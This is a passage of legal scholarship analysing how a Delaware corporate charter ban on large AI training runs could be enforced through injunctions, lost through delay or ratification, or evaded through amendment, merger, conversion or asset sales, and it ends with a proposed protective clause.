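The Court of Chancery can move quickly by the standards of litigation. The Semrush stockholder sued on 7 October 2025, and a week later Vice Chancellor Will agreed to expedite the case and hold an injunction hearing in about 45 days. The stockholder asked for a restraining order on 20 October, and she refused it on the 31st. *Fishing Gear Founder Beats Immediate TRO Bid* (Rutz, 2026) reports that in April 2026 another judge of the court also refused a restraining order and planned an injunction hearing in about 45 days,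 in a dispute over a fishing products business.

The table applies the Semrush schedule to a run that starts on 1 March. In one scenario, a stockholder learns of the run from a news report and the company hands over the board minutes without objecting. In the other, the charter contains the notice clause.

| Event | No notice clause | 90 days' notice |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff learns of the run | 1 April | 1 December |
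| Plaintiff receives board minutes | 8 April | Already has the estimate |
| Plaintiff sues | 12 April | 15 December |
| Judge agrees to expedite | 19 April | 22 December |
| Injunction hearing | 3 June | 5 February |
| Run starts | 1 March | 1 March, if the judge allows it |
| Run ends | 29 May | 29 May, if the judge allows it |

Without notice, the hearing takes place five days after the model is finished. The stockholder's only real chance of stopping the run is a restraining order. If he asks for one when he sues and the judge takes 11 days, as Will did, the order comes on 23 April. By then Example Labs has used 2.4 × 10^26 operations, well over twice what its charter allows. A judge can rule faster in an emergency, and the claim faces a lower standard because it only has to be non-frivolous. But a dispute over the minutes would use up the time. In *Floreani*, even the original schedule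 put the trial 99 days after the siblings' second demand.

Notice gives the judge more than three weeks between the hearing and the planned start, but that may still be too short. McCormick took 105 days after the argument to decide the lenders' motion. The parties in that case had agreed to an order preserving the $75 million in the meantime, and the last sentence of the notice clause serves the same purpose for a training run.

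A trustee who gets prompt notice also has one less excuse for suing late. Will refused the restraining order partly because the stockholder had sued two months after Semrush announced its repurchases, then waited almost two more weeks to file his motion. A trustee who receives an estimate on 1 December and sues in late February should expect to be refused too.

### Orders after the model exists

If the run finishes first, the plaintiff can still try to control what Example Labs does with the model. Before trial, a judge can apply the usual test and order the company not to sell or copy it, because such an order is a prohibition. An order to delete the weights would compel the company to act, and McCormick explained that a Delaware judge can grant that kind of order only after a trial or on undisputed facts. A sensible plaintiff would first ask for an order against moving the weights, then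 seek deletion at trial.

The original three drafts give weak support for even the first request, because none of them forbids using the model. The lenders in McCormick's case had a similar problem, since the breach they proved did not clearly justify the order they wanted. The longer power draft largely solves this problem. Under the duty draft, a judge could still order a remedy for the directors' disloyalty, but the stockholder would have to explain why leaving a profitable model unused helps the corporation.

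Further training is easier to stop. If the charter counts together all runs that build on the same model, every additional round of fine-tuning is a new violation. A judge could forbid those rounds while letting the company use the model as it stands. That would matter to people who mainly worry that each model will help produce a stronger one, although Example Labs could still use the finished model to write code for a permitted run.

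Dissolving the company could make matters worse. Under section 284, the court can appoint trustees or receivers to wind up its affairs, and they would have to consider the creditors. The model might be Example Labs' most valuable asset, and the highest bidder might be a rival with no ban in its charter, so the Attorney General would also need to ask for an order restricting the sale. No order would help much if Example Labs had already published the weights, because anyone could have downloaded a copy.

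## Losing the ban through delay, ratification or amendment

A stockholder who knows about a forbidden training run and waits too long to sue may lose the right to challenge it. Delaware judges apply laches, a defence against stale claims, when a plaintiff delays unreasonably and the delay harms the defendant. Laches can bar a challenge to a voidable act but not to a void one. The Delaware Supreme Court changed how it distinguishes the two in *Moelis* in January 2026, which probably made a charter ban on training easier to lose.

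### A suit nine years late

The investment bank Moelis & Company went public in 2014. The day before trading began, it signed an agreement with its founder, Ken Moelis, and entities he controlled. The agreement required the board to get consent from his side before taking eighteen kinds of action, including adopting a budget and investing more than $20 million in a new line of business. According to Moelis & Company's *Appellant's Opening Brief* (2024), the bank disclosed the agreement in its prospectus and in every later annual report. A pension fund that had bought shares in 2014 sued on 13 March 2023.

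The fund argued that the agreement took away powers that section 141(a) gives the board unless the charter provides otherwise. Laster agreed, and held that the terms were void, so the fund could not be too late to challenge them. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed him on 20 January 2026. Potter Anderson's *W. Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund v. Moelis & Co* explains that the justices asked whether the fund had shown that "there are no lawful means" by which the bank could have reached the same arrangement. The bank could have put the same terms in its charter, so they were at most voidable. The justices did not decide whether the terms were valid.

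The remaining question was whether the fund had waited too long to sue. The justices borrowed the three-year limit for ordinary lawsuits and counted it from 2014, when the parties signed the agreement. They treated the signing as a single act with continuing effects, rejecting the fund's argument that the agreement was a continuing wrong. They also presumed that the delay had harmed the bank, although nobody disputed the facts and the case didn't depend on any witness's memory.

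### Whether a forbidden run is void or voidable

Example Labs could have conducted its covered training run lawfully by first amending its charter to remove the ban, so a breach of the power draft looks voidable under the *Moelis* test. Laster calls the test "hypothetical legal significance" because it depends on whether a lawful route existed, not on whether the company took one. The challenger has to show that no lawful route existed. Whether the stockholders would have voted for the amendment also does not seem to matter.

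James Janison, a lawyer who represents stockholders, applies the same reasoning to bylaws in *How Moelis’ Void/Voidable Distinction May Affect Advance Notice Bylaw Challenges* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. If a charter bans a type of bylaw and the board adopts one anyway, the bylaw appears voidable, because the company could have amended the charter first. But Janison points out that the Delaware Supreme Court called invalid bylaws void from the start in a 2024 footnote, which *Moelis* did not overrule.

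The best argument that a forbidden training run is void comes from *Moelis*. The justices define void acts to include those that a charter specifically prohibits and "for which no implicit authority may be rationally surmised". Laster notes that no Delaware charter can be made permanently unamendable. If the possibility of amendment always made a breach voidable, no act could be void merely because a charter prohibited it, and that part of the definition would have no effect.

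The older cases give this argument some support, but less than they seem to. In *Triplex* (1930), a shoe company issued shares without stating their number in its charter, as the law then required. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the shares were void and that a later charter amendment could not validate them. The court relied on *Triplex* sixty years later to void the extra votes of STAAR Surgical's chief executive. Laster thinks both cases would come out differently today, since each company could have written the right words into its charter. But each charter only failed to authorise what the company did and did not prohibit it, so a judge could accept Laster's view of those cases and still treat an express ban more strictly.

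A Delaware judge would probably still call the forbidden training run voidable, because the justices treated the lawful-means question as the test and only quoted the definition before reaching it. That conclusion is easier to reach under the duty draft, which leaves the company's power to train intact. Anyone enforcing any of the three drafts should assume that delay can defeat the claim.

### Whether each run starts a new claim

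Suppose Example Labs announces its five-year compute contract on 1 March 2027. A stockholder who asks a judge in April 2030 to set aside the remaining two years is presumptively too late, because the signing was the wrongful act. But if the company starts a new covered run in June 2030, that run should give rise to its own claim, because the charter forbids each run. This should hold even if the run uses chips from a contract that can no longer be challenged.

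The Delaware Supreme Court's *BRP Group, Inc. v. Wagner* (2026) gives this some support. Ruby Wagner had challenged consent rights in another stockholders' agreement more than three years after the company signed it. She conceded that *Moelis* barred her challenge to the terms themselves, but argued that she had also challenged how they applied in practice. The justices rejected this argument because she had not alleged that anyone had used the rights. Their reasoning suggests that a later use might have supported a new claim, though they did not have to decide that. Moelis & Company had itself argued that such claims would survive the time bar.

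Example Labs might answer that its board approved a programme of ten runs in 2027, and that the later runs are only effects of that vote. That answer would be stronger if the charter forbade only the vote, as the first half of the duty draft does. But the power draft forbids conducting a run, and the second half of the duty draft requires directors to prevent one, so a breach of either is not complete when the board votes.

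A company can defend against even a timely claim by pleading acquiescence, meaning that the plaintiff knew of the conduct and behaved as though she accepted it. A safety trustee who did not object to three training runs could face that defence when she challenged a fourth. The charter could provide that failing to object to one run does not waive an objection to another. A request for an emergency order can fail for delay well within the three-year period. The Semrush stockholder lost partly because he had waited two months.

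If a defendant conceals a training run that breaches the ban, Delaware judges will generally pause the time limit for suing until a reasonably careful plaintiff would have discovered the breach. The fund that sued Moelis & Company had no such excuse for its delay, because the company published its agreement every year.

### Approving the run afterwards

If a forbidden act is voidable, the company may be able to repair it. McCarter & English's *Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law* explains that until 2014, a company could not ratify some acts that were void because they broke the statute or its own charter. According to Duane Morris' *DGCL Now Provides Mechanism to Ratify Certain Defective Corporate Acts*, the legislature then added sections 204 and 205, partly to undo the STAAR Surgical decisions. Under section 204, the board passes a resolution identifying and approving the defective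 act, and the stockholders must sometimes vote too. Under section 205, the Court of Chancery can declare the act valid or invalid.

These sections cover only a "defective corporate act". AQB's *PRE14A*, a company filing that reprints section 204, defines the term. Except for faulty share issues and director elections, the act must be "within the power of a corporation under subchapter II", the part of the DGCL on corporate powers, both now and when the company took it. It must also be void or voidable because of a "failure of authorization", which includes a failure to authorise or carry out an act in compliance with the charter.

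Example Labs would point to the word "a". The definition refers to acts taken on behalf of "the corporation" but requires them to be within the power of "a corporation". Any ordinary Delaware corporation can buy computing capacity and train a model. On this reading, the training run falls within the definition even under the power draft. The company merely failed to comply with its charter, and the board can ratify the run.

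A stockholder would answer that subchapter II does not give every corporation the same powers. The official synopsis of the 2024 amendments confirms that a charter can remove powers listed in section 122, so a company whose charter denies the power to train never had that power. Removing the ban later would not make earlier training ratifiable, because the act must also have been within the company's power at the time. Faegre Drinker's *Ratification of Defective Corporate Acts* (2024) likewise describes defective acts as ones "within the corporation's powers", but it is a general guide and does not resolve what happens when a charter has reduced those powers.

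The stockholder's reading better fits the purpose of the two sections, which is to repair mistakes in how a company approved something. A ban on training is not a rule about how to approve training. But the choice between "a" and "the" gives the company a reasonable argument, so a drafter should not leave the question to a judge.

Under the duty draft, the answer depends on the version in the charter. If the clause removes the board's authority to approve a covered run, the company still had the power to conduct one, and the defect is plainly a failure of authorisation. The stockholder would have to argue that a board with no authority to approve a run beforehand cannot approve it afterwards. If the clause imposes only a duty, the compute contract was properly authorised and there may be nothing to ratify. The directors' breach remains in either case. The Delaware Code's *Ratification of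 defective corporate acts and stock* (2024) provides that a ratified act is not void or voidable "solely as a result of a failure of authorization", which does not affect claims for disloyalty. A vote to ratify might be a second breach, since the directors "shall not approve" a covered run.

### Acts that somebody deliberately refused

Opponents of a run could also argue from *Nguyen v. View* (2017) that section 204 cannot ratify an act that a stockholder deliberately rejected. View, a glass maker, needed Paul Nguyen's consent to a round of financing because he held most of its common stock. He withdrew his consent, and the company closed the financing anyway. An arbitrator later found the financing invalid, which cast doubt on later rounds worth roughly $500 million. View's board tried to ratify all of these rounds under section 204. Joseph Slights, a judge of the Court of Chancery, refused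 to dismiss Nguyen's challenge. He reasoned that a stockholder's deliberate refusal is a rejection of the act, not a failure to authorise it.

The legislature narrowed one part of that reasoning in 2018 by changing the definition so that a missing approval would not by itself place an act outside a corporation's power. But according to the bill's synopsis, judges could still decline to validate an act when someone had deliberately withheld a required consent.

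A charter ban looks like a deliberate refusal that the stockholders gave in advance. Example Labs would reply that nobody voted on this particular training run, whereas Nguyen rejected a particular financing. If the charter required the safety trustee's consent and the trustee had said no, the case would be very close to Nguyen's. Under section 205, a judge also considers whether the people who approved the act believed they were complying with the charter, and directors who had heard the general counsel read out the ban could not claim that they did.

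The board could also try to ratify a training run without a stockholder vote. Section 204 requires a vote if the DGCL or the charter would have required one on the original act, and no statute requires stockholders to vote on a training run. Stockholders could respond that the run could lawfully have started only after a charter amendment, which they would have had to approve. To avoid this argument, the charter could forbid the company to ratify a covered run without the vote needed to repeal the ban.

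Under the Delaware Code's *Proceedings regarding validity of defective corporate acts and stock*, opponents must bring most challenges to a ratification within 120 days after it takes effect or the required notice is given, whichever is later. Someone who should have received notice but did not can sue after that.

### Taking the ban out of the charter

Example Labs could repeal its ban instead of breaching it, and all three drafts are equally vulnerable to repeal. Section 242 allows a corporation to change anything in its charter, including its "powers and purposes". The board must first adopt a resolution declaring the amendment advisable, and then a majority of the outstanding voting stock must approve it.

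Section 102(b)(4) lets a charter make amendments harder by requiring a larger share of the votes, the separate approval of one class of stock, or the approval of a larger number of directors. Under section 242(b)(4), the company can repeal such a requirement only by the same larger vote, so a bare majority cannot get around it by repealing the requirement before the ban.

Suppose Example Labs has 1,000 votes outstanding. The founders hold 501, and other stockholders cast 399 of the remaining 499. The 100 uncast votes count against the amendment, because the thresholds apply to all outstanding stock.

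| Votes required | Total needed | Needed beyond the founders' | Share of the 399 other votes cast |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Majority | 501 | 0 | 0% |
| 75% | 750 | 249 | 62% |
| 90% | 900 | 399 | 100% |

Under the ordinary rule, the founders can repeal the ban by themselves once the board proposes repeal. Under a 75% requirement, they must persuade most of the other voters. Under a 90% requirement, a single vote against repeal is enough to defeat it at this turnout. But 75% may not be hard to reach if investors expect a covered run to make them rich.

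If the safety trustee holds the only share of a special class, and the charter requires that class to approve any change to the ban, the trustee can use its class vote to block an amendment that all the other stockholders support. The charter has to state this right because section 242(b)(2) gives a class its own vote only in limited cases, such as when an amendment harms that class's special rights. In a 2024 case about Fox and Snap, the Delaware Supreme Court held that losing the ability to sue officers for damages was not such a harm. Losing a training ban that protected all stockholders alike probably would not be one either.

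Lawyers once had reason to doubt that a charter could grant a veto this strong. In *Jones Apparel*, Strine suggested that a charter might not be able to restrict the board's role in approving mergers and charter amendments. The agreement in *Moelis* required consent for both, and the justices held that its terms could have been put in a charter. Laster reads this as implicitly rejecting the idea that there are some board powers a charter cannot restrict.

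### Mergers, asset sales and moving to another state

A supermajority rule for amendments may not apply when a company achieves the same result in another way. Delaware judges treat each procedure in the DGCL as legally independent, so a company that uses one need not satisfy the requirements of another. Laster writes that the Delaware Supreme Court held in 1936 that a company could not cancel preferred stockholders' accumulated dividends by amending its charter, but in 1940 allowed a company to eliminate such dividends through a merger.

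Example Labs could use the same method by merging into a newly formed company whose charter has a one-line purpose clause and no ban. Unless the charter provides otherwise, the merger needs approval from the board and a majority of the outstanding stock, and the founders hold that majority. Wording in the charter can prevent this. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), preferred stockholders had a class vote on harmful charter changes "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". The Delaware Supreme Court held that those words entitled them to vote on a merger that eliminated their charter rights.

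Moving the company to another state raises the same problem. Since 2022, section 266 has let holders of a majority of the outstanding stock convert a Delaware corporation into a company of another state. Before that, every stockholder had to agree. The charter of The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, required a two-thirds vote for certain amendments. When the company proposed to move to Nevada in 2024, a stockholder argued that the two-thirds rule applied because the move would replace the charter. The Court of Chancery disagreed, because a conversion is not an amendment and the charter did not mention conversions. Example Labs could drop its ban in the same way, and section 124 and the Delaware cases on it would no longer apply to the company.

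A stockholder could argue that the move was unfair, but would have trouble winning. In *Maffei v. Palkon* (2025), the Delaware Supreme Court applied the business judgment rule to TripAdvisor's decision to move to Nevada, even though Nevada law might reduce the directors' future liability. The justices noted that the company was not trying to escape any existing or threatened claim. Example Labs's move would look worse if the company announced it a week before a planned covered run.

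Selling the business takes the fewest votes. Under section 271, a company needs stockholder approval to sell all or substantially all of its assets, but the board can sell less than that alone. In *Gimbel v. Signal* (1974), the Court of Chancery found that a conglomerate did not need a stockholder vote to sell its oil business, which represented 26% of its assets and 41% of its net worth. Example Labs' board might sell the company's training cluster and unreleased models to a new company owned by the same investors, and keep its business serving existing models. Example Labs' charter would still contain the ban, but the buyer would conduct the run. The duty draft requires directors to prevent a covered run by "the Corporation", so it would not apply to the buyer's run. The longer power draft denies the company the power to supply computing capacity for a covered run, but an outright sale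 of chips might not count as supplying capacity.

A clause that closes most of these routes might read:

> Without the approval of 90% of the outstanding voting power and the Safety Trustee's written consent, the Corporation shall not remove or weaken this Article, ratify a breach of it, or in any year transfer any model or more than 10% of its computing capacity to an entity whose governing document lacks this Article. This applies whether the change occurs by amendment, merger, consolidation, conversion, sale of assets or otherwise.

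The trustee would have to sue before a merger or sale closed, because Noble read section 124 in *SEPTA v. Volgenau* as preventing stockholders from having a completed deal undone. The clause also cannot stop the Delaware legislature from changing the DGCL, which is part of every charter.

The 90% requirement covers only changes that remove or weaken the ban, so Example Labs can tighten it by an ordinary majority. The company may need to do so when developers learn to train a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations. Sometimes it will be unclear whether a change weakens the ban, for example if a new threshold measures capability instead of computation. The charter could let the trustee decide in those cases.
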